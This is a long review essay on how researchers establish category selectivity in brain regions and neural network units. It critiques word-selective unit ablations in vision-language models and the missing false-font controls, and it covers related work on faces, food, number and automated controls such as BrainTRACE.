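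False-font strings have the same blanks at their edges as words, so they supply half of what a space bigram detects. A round false character may also partly activate a unit tuned to G or O. Agrawal and Dehaene similarly suggest that a unit selective for the letter O might respond to a picture of a ball. Learning to read can produce such a unit even if it also responds to things other than letters.

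This account comes from measuring responses and tracing connections. Unlike the 2021 study, it includes no ablation experiment, so it does not show how much the network's reading depends on these units.

### Later networks and recordings from neurons

Later models have changed how the units are arranged and what the network learns. *Topographic Neural Networks show neural recycling of labile units during reading acquisition* (2022) studies where a region for words forms in a network whose units have positions on a sheet, as neurons do in cortex. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) applies the idea of a twin to language in general. It takes a network trained on ImageNet, trains it further to both classify objects and produce numerical representations of language, and examines how this affects units selective for other categories.

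van Vliet, Rinkinen and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses*, compared a network with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. Their stimuli included symbols, consonant strings, pseudowords and words, so they could test whether successive layers reproduced the way human responses change from one kind of string to the next. van Vliet and colleagues raised the vocabulary to 10,000 Finnish words. They found that two changes were essential for human-like behaviour: adding noise to the units' activations, and showing each word during training as often as its frequency in the language would suggest.

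The letter code also makes predictions about real neurons, which fMRI cannot test directly. In *Distilling the neural code of invariant visual word recognition*, Agrawal compared the network with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques that had trained on spelling tasks for five days. Most neurons encoded a letter's position in the image, but some encoded its position in the string. That mixture is closer to the network's middle layers than to avgIT, perhaps because the macaques had so little practice.

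Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, recorded over 1,000 neurons in 21 people who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their epileptic seizures. One neuron in the left fusiform gyrus fired about 170 milliseconds after each written word appeared and stayed at its resting level during speech. Other neurons in the same region were sensitive to particular letters. The journal's editors judged the evidence incomplete, partly because the study did not establish how many neurons behave this way. The participants read real sentences, so the study does not show how these neurons would respond to false fonts.

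## Locating word-selective units in vision-language models

Large vision-language models have no illiterate counterparts like the ones Agrawal and Dehaene trained, so researchers looking for word-selective units in them have to rely on control images and on what the model can still do after they ablate the units. Honarmand and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used both. Their ablations are good evidence that a localiser made for people can find units that matter more for a reading task than for some other tasks. But their control images leave open whether those units respond to words, to familiar letters or to any row of small shapes.

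### From word images to ablated units

Their main model, Qwen2-VL-72B, has an image encoder, a small module called the merger that passes on the encoder's output, and a language decoder that writes the answer. The decoder consists of 80 transformer blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. Honarmand and colleagues looked for word-selective units in the decoder's MLPs, in five steps:

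1. They showed the model images of words, scrambled words, faces and objects with the prompt "Describe the image", and recorded each unit's activations.
2. For each unit, they calculated a t-statistic that compared words with the other three categories combined.
3. They ranked the units by t and set the activations of the top share to zero.
4. They showed the damaged model 200 real words and 200 pseudowords and asked whether each was a real word. They enlarged the ablated share until accuracy fell below 65 per cent.
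5. They tested the resulting model on 50 new words and 50 new pseudowords, and on two tests of other abilities.

The images came from the localiser of Saygin and colleagues. Its faces and objects are line drawings, which are a stricter control than photographs.

The words and pseudowords came from the Rapid Online Assessment of Reading, a test for people. A score of 65 per cent is one standard deviation below the human average, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when the researchers had ablated 6.89 per cent of the decoder's MLP units. They repeated the test with 20 random samples of the localiser's images and averaged the scores.

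### Which abilities the ablation impaired

The other two tests did not require the model to read words in an image. In Raven's matrices, it had to choose which of five panels completed a pattern of shapes. In Kempler's test of sentence comprehension, it had to choose which of two pictures matched a sentence given as typed text.

As a control, Honarmand and colleagues ablated the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer. The table gives the changes in normalised accuracy.

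| Test | Top-ranked units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Telling words from pseudowords | −32% | −21% |
| Raven's matrices | No significant drop | −21% |
| Kempler's sentences | +10% | −13% |

Only the targeted ablation reduced reading accuracy to below 65 per cent. But random ablation did about two thirds as much damage to reading, so the two ablations differ more in their effects on the other tests. The model did not need the units selected by the ranking to solve puzzles or match sentences to pictures. These units may have a special role in reading, or they may respond to rows of small shapes, which the other two tests seldom contain.

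The significance tests compare the intact model's score with 20 scores from the ablated model, one for each sample of localiser images. They show that the result does not depend on which images were used to locate the units. However, all 20 scores on Raven's matrices come from the same 12 easy puzzles, so the ablated model might do worse on harder ones. The improvement on Kempler's sentences also needs an explanation, since removing units that serve only reading should not change that score.

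The size of the ablated set also matters, as *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows for language models. Ablating the 0.5 per cent of units that its localiser ranked highest lowered scores on a grammar benchmark by 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. With 5 per cent of units ablated, the drops were 15.17 and 12.72 per cent, so using the localiser to choose units made much less difference. Honarmand and colleagues ablated an even larger set.

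They also tried the method on two other models, Molmo-72B and PixTral-12B. Ablation lowered reading accuracy in both but did not significantly change performance on Raven's matrices.

### The size and place of the ablated set

The researchers kept ablating more units until reading accuracy fell below 65 per cent, so the drop itself proves little. Ablating enough units of any kind would have the same effect. The final test used new words, which shows that the impairment extends beyond the words used to choose the number of units, but does not resolve this objection.

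The objection does not apply to Raven's matrices, because the researchers did not use the puzzles to decide when to stop ablating units. A fairer random control would ablate more units, until it impaired reading as much as ablating the word-selective units did. That would probably sharpen the contrast, since random ablation had already lowered the puzzle score by 21 per cent while doing less damage to reading.

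The choice of layers is harder to defend. Honarmand and colleagues ablated units in the image encoder, the merger, the decoder's self-attention layers and the decoder's MLPs. In the first three, the score on Raven's matrices fell faster than reading accuracy. They then defined the word-selective units as those in the MLPs, where ablation selectively impaired reading. Choosing the best of four places makes a chance result more likely, although the results from the other two models reduce that concern.

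This comparison also does not show that the image encoder lacks word-selective units. The researchers ablated attention-layer outputs in the encoder, but the selective effect in the decoder came from MLPs. The difference could reflect the type of layer as well as its place in the model. Units that respond preferentially to text do exist in image encoders. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to pictures with little in common except that they contain text. Maps of which pixels drove these neurons highlighted the text.

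An encoder might detect text and pass it to a decoder that uses it for many tasks. Damage to the encoder would then impair more than reading, as it did here, even if some of its units responded more to words than to other stimuli.

The decoder's activations may also reflect the answer the model is about to give. With the prompt "Describe the image", the model will probably quote a printed word but name a drawn object. A unit that prepares the model to quote text could therefore rank highly in the localiser even if it did not respond specifically to letter shapes.

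### What the localiser could not separate

Because the t-statistic pooled the three controls, a unit could rank high without even responding more strongly to intact words than to scrambled ones. Comparing words with each control separately would show whether it does, without requiring new images.

The localiser's designers did make separate comparisons in people. They marked each eight-year-old's VWFA by comparing words with objects, then used other scans to confirm that it responded more to words than to objects, faces and scrambled words. They had also shown the same children false fonts at age five. In the children who could not yet read, the tissue that later became the VWFA did not respond more to letters than to false fonts or faces, but in those who could already read, it did respond preferentially to letters. Honarmand and colleagues borrowed the four categories used at age eight,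 which did not include false fonts.

Reanalysing the existing activations cannot replace testing the model with false fonts, but the ablation results narrow the possibilities a little. If the units detected lines or junctions of every kind, ablating them should also have impaired performance on Raven's matrices, which consist of shapes. The results don't rule out units that detect rows of small, separate characters, because ablating those would impair reading but hardly affect the puzzles.

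The lack of a false-font control undermines the description of the units as selective for visual word forms, but the finding that removing them impaired one task more than others would hold even if all of them responded equally to false fonts.

### Judging words and reading letters

The localiser compares words with things that are not strings of letters, while the reading test compares words with pseudowords, which are also strings of letters. A unit that detects letters would separate the localiser's images perfectly but could not tell "able" from "ablood", which requires knowing which strings are words. Ablating that unit might still impair performance on the test, since a model has to identify the letters before it can judge whether they form a word.

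Some of the damaged model's mistakes suggest that it could still identify letters. It described "albust" as a real word with no meaning, and "hus" as a noun meaning "husk". In both cases it copied the string correctly but misjudged whether it was a real word. Other answers were blank, or consisted of repeated phrases or unrelated Chinese characters. These count as reading errors, but the model may have had trouble producing any answer at all. Asking it only to copy each string, and scoring unusable answers separately, would show how much of the 32 per cent drop comes from failing to recognise letters.

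Honarmand and colleagues broke the impairment down further by testing the model on strings that are easy to confuse with real words by sound or by spelling. The damaged model did 8 per cent worse on strings such as "beaf", which sounds like a real word. Its accuracy did not fall significantly on strings such as "golve", which swaps two letters of "glove". If the ablated units mainly encoded the identity and order of letters, accuracy should have fallen at least as much on the strings with swapped letters. However, the p-value for those strings was only just above 0.05, so the test does not show that spelling was unaffected.

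Typeface also affected the damaged model, though not the intact one. The damaged model did better in Comic Sans and in OpenDyslexic, a font designed for people with dyslexia, than in Arial, and worse in the irregular typeface Papyrus. This suggests that its remaining reading ability depended more on the exact shapes of the letters. A model close to failing may also be more sensitive to any change in the image.

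### The match with the human VWFA

To compare the units with the brain, Honarmand and colleagues used fMRI data from another group. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-minute test that locates 14 brain regions. Participants watch videos of faces, scenes, objects, body parts or text while they do unrelated auditory tasks.

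Honarmand and colleagues gave the same videos to the model and predicted each VWFA voxel's response as a weighted sum of the units' activations. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. They then compared the highest-ranked units with equal numbers of random units, using sets of 0.25 to 5 per cent of all units.

The highest-ranked units predicted the brain data better than random ones when the sets were small, but the advantage disappeared above about 1.25 per cent. The researchers suggest that highly ranked units resemble one another, so adding more of them contributes less new information than adding random units, which are more varied. This is plausible, and the researchers could test it by using the highest-ranked units for faces as the control, since those should also resemble one another.

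The researchers ablated a set of units more than five times as large as the largest set with a clear advantage. The brain comparison therefore supports treating the top-ranked units as counterparts of the VWFA, but gives no particular reason to treat the other four fifths of the ablated units that way. It does not affect the ablation results, because a model could rely for reading on units that resemble nothing in the brain.

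The "words" in these videos were six-letter consonant strings, so a good prediction is not evidence that the units and the VWFA share a preference for real words. The VWFA may also respond to images without letters. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) identifies images that typify each of twelve visual regions of the human brain, and for the VWFA these include many pictures of food. The paper suggests that dense textures and repeated round elements resemble the patterns in strings of letters. Units that respond to such textures might predict VWFA activity quite well.

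### Topo-Omni's word region

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, used the localiser of Marvi and colleagues to look for a word region in a different kind of model, Topo-Omni. They built it from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which accepts images, sound and text, by giving its units positions on a flat sheet and training it further so that nearby units responded alike. Topo-Omni has clusters of units that prefer the same category, much like the patches in the cortex.

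The researchers located the model's word region, 261 units in the image encoder, by comparing responses to text and objects, and measured the region's responses in separate runs. The region responded more to text than to the other categories, with a d′ of 0.19, which means a text video would produce a stronger response than a control video only about 55 per cent of the time. The face region had a d′ of 0.36, and a region for language in the text-processing part of the model had a d′ of 1.39.

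The paired t-value for the word region was 16.9, which looks far more impressive than the d′. The test treats the 261 units as separate observations, and nearly all of them differ in the same direction. But Topo-Omni's training encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike, so many of them provide almost the same evidence.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the region's average responses to ten conditions, five visual and five auditory, with those of the VWFA in six people. The correlation was 0.61 (p = 0.063), which is compatible with either a fairly close resemblance or none. For the face region, the correlation was 0.88 (p = 0.012).

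The main problem with the word region is the comparison that defined it. To make the most of scanning time, Marvi and colleagues placed the consonant strings over object videos that they had cut into a grid and scrambled. The text videos therefore differ from the object videos both in containing letters and in lacking intact objects. A unit that responds at 2 to scrambled videos, with or without letters, and at 1 to intact objects would seem to prefer text even though the letters make no difference. Showing the scrambled videos without letters would identify such units.

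Marvi and colleagues searched only the part of the left hemisphere where the VWFA normally lies, and compared their results with those of a separate localiser that used words and line drawings. AlKhamissi and colleagues similarly restricted their search to the image encoder, but decided to do so after the fact. Without the restriction, selective regions also appeared in the part of the model that processes language. A word region in the image encoder could have quite a different role from Honarmand and colleagues' decoder units, even though both groups relate their findings to the VWFA.

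### Controls made from the word itself

Two studies from October 2026 used more closely matched controls, with a separate control for each word. Both examined vision transformers, which many vision-language models use as image encoders. They investigated what information about words the whole list of activations contains, not which units are selective for words.

In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) placed each word on 96 photographs that contained no other text. Each control image used the same photograph but replaced the word with a phase-scrambled patch of the same colour in the same position. Subtracting the control activations from the word activations removes the effects of the photograph and of having something printed on it. The difference still includes responses to everything that distinguishes lettering from a cloudy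 texture, such as sharp lines, junctions and familiar letters.

The researchers then made another subtraction. If D(w) is the average difference between word w and its controls, they calculated

word direction = D(w) − average of D over the whole vocabulary.

Comparing words with other words cancels out anything that all words share, including a general response to lettering, and leaves only how one word differs from the others. The scrambled patch can still correct for differences in length or amount of ink, since a longer word has a larger patch. But Gjølbye and colleagues report that leaving out the scrambled controls did not change their conclusions, so the evidence depends mainly on the comparison between words.

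That comparison included two large DINOv3 models, which learn from images without captions or labels. For 60 per cent of countries, these models placed the capital's name among the ten words with the most similar directions, out of 1,560 candidates. Random choice would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The models placed synonyms among the nearest ten only 6 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for words that differed by one letter. Their activations therefore reflect some meaning but much more spelling.

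In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained classifiers to predict the number of letters in a word from a network's activations. A classifier could succeed by using the width of the printed word, without any information about its letters. They therefore used a much simpler control, a plain rectangle as long and as tall as the word. Training a classifier on the rectangles shows how well it can predict the number of letters from width alone.

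They put the scores on a common scale before subtracting one from the other:

gain = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

With four ranges of word length, chance is 25 per cent. If a classifier is 85 per cent accurate for words and 70 per cent for rectangles, the gains are 0.8 and 0.6, and the corrected score is 0.2. This correction can be too severe. A network might count letters perfectly and also register their total width. The classifier would then do as well on rectangles as on words, and the corrected score would be zero.

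Karki and colleagues used the rectangles only for letter count and for whether a word was concrete or abstract. Abstract words tend to be longer, so a word's visible length gives clues to both properties, and the rectangles control for that. They would be a poor control for locating word-selective units because they have no strokes. The phase-scrambled patches would be somewhat better, but a unit that responded to any sharp, letter-like shape would still appear word-selective with either control.

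### Stability tests and better random controls

Better images would not show whether the method finds the same units each time. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, proposed five checks for claims that a small set of neurons controls a model's behaviour. They tried them on neurons that another group had linked to false answers in language models. The method for finding these neurons trains a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible. The checks are as follows:

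1. Count how many of the selected neurons correlate above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set.
2. Repeat the selection on random resamples of the data and measure how far the sets overlap.
3. Repeat it with a classifier that spreads its weight over correlated neurons, and see whether the same neurons come out on top.
4. Compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons in the same layers.
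5. Repeat the selection on other data sets and other models.

In one model, 19 of the 22 neurons that the method selected across three data sets had a close counterpart among the unselected neurons. Resampling often selected different neurons, and changing the classifier kept at most a quarter of the original ones. Suppressing the selected neurons still changed accuracy by a statistically significant 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in another. Cavus and colleagues conclude that neurons can predict and influence a behaviour without being uniquely responsible for it.

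The third check matters less for Honarmand and colleagues' work because they ranked each unit separately. Two similar units would have similar t-values, whereas a classifier that uses few neurons may keep one and drop the other at random. Resampling is more important. The share of selected units in each decoder block hardly varied across their 20 samples of images, but a block could have contributed different units each time.

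The Jaccard index measures this directly by dividing the number of units that two sets share by the number that appear in either. Two random sets that each contain 6.89 per cent of the units would have an index of about 0.04. Cavus and colleagues suggest treating anything below 0.7 as a warning, so two sets of equal size should share at least 82 per cent of their units. Reporting the index at several set sizes would show whether the top 1 per cent is more stable than the top 7 per cent.

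Random controls also need improvement. They must match the selected units in number per layer, because when Honarmand and colleagues drew random units from the whole network instead, the model often produced nonsense or nothing at all. Even with this matching, random units differ from highly ranked ones in how active they are and how much they resemble one another. Cavus and colleagues propose, but did not test, using neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones as controls. If ablating those neurons had the same effect, the original selection would not be special.

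Another useful control for word-selective units is to ablate the same number of units from the same layers that rank highest for objects or faces. A localiser also selects these units, and they probably resemble one another about as much as the word-selective units do. If ablating them also impaired reading and spared performance on Raven's matrices, the original result would be little evidence of an effect specific to word-selective units.

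### The missing false-font test

No published study appears to have tested the word-selective units of a vision-language model with matched false fonts. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used the nonsense word "zarp" to test whether CLIP responds to the text in an image or to its colour. CLIP matched the image to the label with the most similar text. This shows how strongly CLIP relies on letters, but "zarp" is a pseudoword written in familiar letters, not a false font.

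Suitable images already exist. Chauhan and colleagues have published the code for their human localiser, which includes text and the matched false fonts BACS-2 and PseudoSloan. A researcher could add these, consonant strings and a script that the model cannot read to the four categories that Honarmand and colleagues used. This should need only modest computing power, since the original experiments ran on two graphics processors.

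To make sure the script is unfamiliar, the researcher should ask the intact model to copy or name characters from several scripts, and use one on which it does no better than chance. The same check on the false fonts would reveal any characters that the model mistakes for letters.

Each claim about a unit then requires a different set of comparisons, and the unit has to pass all of them:

| Claim | Must produce a stronger response | Than each of these |
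|---|---|---|
| Prefers rows of characters | Words, consonant strings, false fonts and the unfamiliar script | Scrambled words, faces, objects |
| Prefers familiar letters | Words and consonant strings | All of the above controls, false fonts, the unfamiliar script |
| Prefers words to unpronounceable strings | Words | All of the above controls, consonant strings |

To support the claim that the units prefer known words, the researcher would also have to include pseudowords. The units should pass the test with both false fonts, because the two fonts match letters on different properties.

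Some units will pass by chance. With six kinds of control image, a unit with no preference will respond most to words in about one in seven samples of images, if the noise is equal and independent across the seven categories. Testing again with new images reduces this to 1 in 49, which still leaves about 20,000 of every million such units. The researcher should therefore also set a minimum difference in advance, for example a d′ of 0.5 against every control, and apply it to words and typefaces that were not used to select the units.

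The image should come before the question in the prompt. Recording activations at both the image tokens and the end of the prompt would then help separate a response to letters from preparation for an answer that quotes them.

The researcher can then ablate units that passed different rows of the table, removing the same number for each row and repeating the test with several numbers fixed beforehand. The researcher should test the damaged models on copying letter strings, telling words from pseudowords, deciding whether two false-font strings match, and solving a larger set of puzzles. Removing units for familiar letters should impair copying but largely spare false-font matching. If it impairs both equally, the units probably handle small shapes in general. Removing units that prefer words to consonant strings should impair telling words from pseudowords more than copying.

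Comparing the new selection with the original 6.89 per cent of units would also show what kind of units the earlier localiser had found. If most of those units respond as strongly to BACS-2 and PseudoSloan as to words, they are better described as units for text-like shapes. If most respond more strongly to words than to false fonts, but equally to words and consonant strings, they are selective for familiar letters. Either result would be compatible with the impairment Honarmand and colleagues observed.

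## Whether a few contrasts can establish selectivity

Adding false fonts and consonant strings to a localiser would still leave a comparison among a handful of image types that the researcher chose beforehand. Ritchie and colleagues argue that this limits what any localiser can show. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experiments on category selectivity sample a few categories, which researchers choose in advance.
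2. Many accounts of what a region codes predict the same ranking of those categories.
3. Therefore the ranking cannot show that the region codes the category at the top.

The second premise is strongest when there are few categories. Suppose we rank the five domains of the fLoc localiser by a property that has nothing to do with a region's function, and the resulting order is random. Written characters have a one in five chance of coming first, so a researcher who thinks of 50 such properties can expect about ten to fit. With the 720 kinds of picture that Ritchie and colleagues examined in a face region, the chance that the right kind comes first falls to 1 in 720. Real rival properties are harder to eliminate than random ones because they resemble the category. Characters could rank first on "small shapes in a row", "symbols people learn at school" and "things with a spoken name that people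 see up close".

This conclusion does not rule out that a region codes a category. Ritchie and colleagues think it is more useful to ask which visual properties matter for behaviour. Wen and Bi (2025), in *Visual cortex through the lens of language*, agree, and add that it is often unclear what should count as a relevant category. But they also note that people do many things, even in a single scene. Someone who meets a dog, for example, may jog past it or stop to play. A theory based on behaviour therefore has to specify which behaviours shape the cortex. Wen and Bi give priority to language, partly because damage to connections with a language area changes how visual cortex represents objects. Testing only a few behaviours raises the same sampling problem as testing only a few categories.

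### Replies to the argument

Researchers who use localisers can accept the conclusion. As Saxe and her co-authors said in the 2006 debate, a region can be a reliable landmark without being a coherent functional unit, and later experiments can determine what it does. This works as long as they treat "face area" and "visual word form area" as names for places, but it does not support the stronger claim that a region is selective for words as such.

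Another reply is that researchers can keep adding controls. Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2017) propose testing for residual category effects, which remain after accounting for visual features. Suppose a region responds at 10 to words and 7 to false fonts, and a model based on strokes and ink predicts 8 and 7. The residuals are 2 and 0, so strokes and ink explain only a third of the difference. The residual still includes the effect of any feature the researcher did not measure. The method can also remove too much. If every word has more ink than every false font, the researcher may attribute to ink a response that familiar letters caused.

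Lesions and electrical stimulation provide evidence that does not depend on ranking responses. Damage to the VWFA can cause pure alexia, and stimulating a face patch distorts how faces look but not other objects. But clinicians and experimenters also test only a few categories, and would miss a problem with musical notation if they never asked the patient to read music. A region can also be necessary for reading because it detects strokes. Such evidence therefore supports the claim that a region contributes more to one task than to the others tested, but does not establish the stronger claim that it codes words.

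### Face cells and general object features

Researchers have mostly used pictures of faces to study the patches of face-selective neurons in macaque inferotemporal cortex. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) analysed these neurons' responses to hundreds of other objects. The pattern of each neuron's graded responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Features from networks trained to recognise objects in general explained this relationship, while colour and simple shape did not.

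For faces, the closest equivalent of a false font is an object that happens to look like a face. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared such objects with matched ones that do not look like faces. Face cells responded mostly to features in the parts of the image that took the place of eyes. One such part might be an egg yolk, which does not look like an eye when seen alone, so a cell that responds to it does not need a real eye. This control changed the description of the cells from detectors of whole faces to detectors of local features that faces usually contain.

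A later study, *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this is only part of what the cells do. The researchers recorded from two face patches in macaques that saw 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated each cell's preferred axis, the direction in a space of image features along which its response increases, once using only the objects and once using only the faces. If a cell applies one general code to everything, the two axes should match.

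When Shi and colleagues averaged responses from 50 to 220 milliseconds after an image appeared, a cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects, and vice versa. They then repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows. Until about 100 milliseconds, the two axes were similar, and the object axes pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie. The face axes then diverged, and in 62 per cent of cells in one patch they reversed direction along the two main dimensions. Nothing comparable happened for objects. Artificial units with a single axis showed no such mismatch, so it is not an artefact of the analysis.

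Vinken and colleagues did not examine how the code changes over time, so both results can be right. A general code may explain why the cells prefer faces to objects, while a later, face-specific code helps to tell one face from another. The later code is better evidence of specialisation, but a localiser that compares faces with objects measures only the preference. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that findings like these are a reason to abandon the idea that a cell has one fixed response to a given stimulus.

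Researchers could use the same design to study reading. They could record from electrodes in the VWFA while people see hundreds of words and hundreds of false-font strings, then calculate an axis from each set. If the axes matched throughout, the region would be using one code for all strings, even if it responded more strongly to words.

### Textures that reproduce the category map

Large parts of the human ventral visual cortex respond more to animals than to objects, or more to big objects than to small ones. To test whether this map is arranged by meaning, as it seems to be, Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) made "texforms" in *Mid-level visual features underlie the high-level categorical organization of the ventral stream*. A texture-synthesis algorithm generates each texform from a photograph. The texform keeps the photograph's local texture and coarse form but loses the clear contours and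 three-dimensional shape that people need to recognise what it shows.

Like false fonts, texforms keep much of the original's visual form but remove its identity. They produced the same large-scale maps as recognisable pictures, and *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* notes that this was true even in the later stages of the visual pathway. Curvature and the intermediate layers of an object-recognition network predicted the patterns well, so a region's preference for animals over objects does not imply that it has identified anything as an animal.

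However, texforms can produce a map similar to that of the original images even when they evoke a smaller difference in response. Suppose a region responds at 8 to animals and 4 to objects, but at 5 to animal texforms and 4 to object texforms. Both comparisons would mark the region as preferring animals, although the difference is three quarters smaller for texforms. Long and colleagues therefore claim only that texture and coarse form account for a substantial portion of the organisation. Their maps are also broad, so the result does not show that texture would explain the preferences of a small patch selective for words.

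### Food and the dispute over colour

Standard localisers include no food, and for decades researchers did not report a food-selective region. Reports came in 2022 and 2023 from analyses of the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) searched for common response patterns without choosing categories in advance, and one of the patterns they found was selective for food. Pennock and colleagues (2023) looked for regions whose voxels responded more to images with more saturated colours, and found that food best predicted the responses of these regions.

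Food tends to be warm in colour, and much of it is round. The equivalent of a false font is therefore an inedible object with a similar colour and shape, such as a yellow crescent moon for a banana. Khosla and colleagues concluded that colour, shape and texture could not fully explain the preference for food. Pennock and colleagues also found a preference for food, but reported that colour made a separate contribution. The two groups disagree mainly about how much of the response colour explains. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) summarise the early studies as showing areas beside the face-selective ones that are selective for food, independent of basic visual features. They also cite evidence of overlapping activations.

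Tools posed a bigger problem for the claim of food selectivity than colour did. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reports that people judged graspable foods and tools to have similar action-related properties, and that the two produced responses similar in location, strength and pattern. These results suggest that the apparent food region may respond to what people can do with an object, a possibility that matching the stimuli for colour would not have revealed.

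The food studies support the first premise of the sampling argument, since experiments with a short list of categories had missed a strong preference for food. They also show that researchers can avoid relying on such a list by using thousands of natural images. But food, plates, hands and warm indoor light appear together in photographs of meals, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Number and untrained networks

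Researchers looking for number-selective units have to separate the number of dots in an image from other properties that change with it. Sixteen dots usually cover more area than four and spread further across the image. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) looked for these units in a network with random weights. One set of images kept the total area of the dots constant, and another kept the boundary around the group constant. They counted a unit as number-selective only if its response changed with the number of dots and did not differ significantly between sets. Some units in the untrained network met both criteria.

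These controls rule out simple responses to area or spread, but perimetric complexity can survive both. For n dots of equal radius r, the outline is 2πrn and the area is πr²n, so

C = (2πrn)² / (4π × πr²n) = n.

When the dots are all the same size and do not overlap, the complexity equals the number of dots, whatever that size or their arrangement. A unit that measured complexity would therefore look like a perfect number detector. Dots of different sizes can distinguish complexity from number. For example, one dot of radius 3 and three of radius 1 make four dots, but their complexity is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3.

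Untrained networks can also contain units that seem selective for objects. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) reports units selective for faces and for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The study used scrambled images and texforms as controls. Units that preferred the gazania, a flower, responded more strongly to intact pictures than to either control, with effect sizes that correspond to a stronger response to the intact picture in about three of four comparisons. These results make it less likely that the units responded only to texture or fragments. But the network had not been trained to recognise flowers, so even a well-controlled preference does not show that a network uses a unit for the category.

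Later work has shifted to comparing networks with brains. In *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* (2026), Dipani and Ratan Murty gave 35 networks a standard human localiser and found that their selectivity differed systematically from that of human visual cortex. So if a unit and a brain region both pass the same localiser, that is weak evidence that they do the same thing.

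### Editing one concept out of an image

Automated methods can test far more categories than a researcher would list. In *MindSimulator*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Natural Scenes Dataset to generate the fMRI response a person would have to any image. They could then collect pictures of a concept such as surfing and find the voxels with the strongest simulated response. This addresses the first premise of the sampling argument but not the second, because pictures of surfing also contain water, people and unusual poses.

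In May 2026, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, in *From Activation to Specificity*, introduced a method called BrainTRACE that searches for such rival explanations. For each concept, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes descriptions of the concept, and an image generator turns them into 200 pictures for the search and 100 for a later test.
2. The language model proposes ten related concepts, such as "beach" and "wave" for surfing, and the generator makes pictures of these without the original concept.
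3. An editing model changes some of the original pictures in up to ten ways each, removing the concept and keeping the rest as far as possible.
4. A vision-language model checks that the concept is absent from the controls.
5. A model trained on fMRI data predicts how strongly each voxel would respond to every picture.

For text, the editor replaced the writing on signs with shapes or paint. This is an automated version of a false font, but it also keeps the sign and its surroundings the same.

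BrainTRACE gives each voxel an activation score, its average response to pictures of the concept, and two specificity scores. One subtracts the average response to the ten related pictures that activate the voxel most from the activation score. The other compares each original picture with the edited version of it that produces the strongest response. A voxel with a response of 5 to both surfing and an empty wave has a high activation score but no specificity.

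Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts. In one participant, 73.4 per cent of the regions that the MindSimulator approach selected had a positive activation score but a negative specificity score. With BrainTRACE, 23 per cent did, 38.7 per cent passed, and the method withheld the rest. More than a third of the regions it reported therefore failed when tested on new images.

The test is very strict, so what the paper calls a false positive may still be a graded preference for the concept. If a voxel's responses to about 90 related pictures follow a bell curve, the ten strongest average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If its responses to pictures of the concept are equally spread, the voxel needs a d′ above 1.7 to score positive. A voxel with a d′ of 1 would fail, even though it would respond more strongly to a picture of the concept than to a randomly chosen control 76 per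 cent of the time.

For words, 99 of the 100 voxels with the highest specificity scores lay inside word regions that the dataset's own localiser had identified. This agreement is encouraging because the automated controls included edits that the localiser lacked. However, it does not show that most voxels in those regions are specific to text.

Nearly all the evidence from edited images also rests on predicted responses. The checks against measured fMRI data used photographs of related concepts that people had already seen in the scanner, not the edited images. A further test of specificity covered 260 combinations of concept and participant. At the 5 per cent level, 173 passed on generated images, but only 47 passed on photographs with measured responses, where about 13 would pass by chance. Golbari and colleagues attribute much of the gap to concepts that rarely appear in those photographs,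 and recommend new scans for these concepts.

Keeping the rest of the scene can also confound a contrast. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* found that face cells in macaques respond to the place where a body implies a face should be, even if something else is there. An edit that replaces a person's head with a plant pot may therefore still activate a face cell. By the same reasoning, painted shapes on a shop sign might activate a word region because people expect writing there. People have less reason to expect writing when they see a false font on a blank screen.

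### Why food images rank high for the VWFA

*Prototypes of the Mind* used a different automated method, which produced an unexpected result for the VWFA. It re-expressed features from a DINOv3 model as combinations of 1,000 visual "prototypes" and predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of these prototypes. To see what a region prefers, the study found the photographs that most activated the prototypes with the largest weights.

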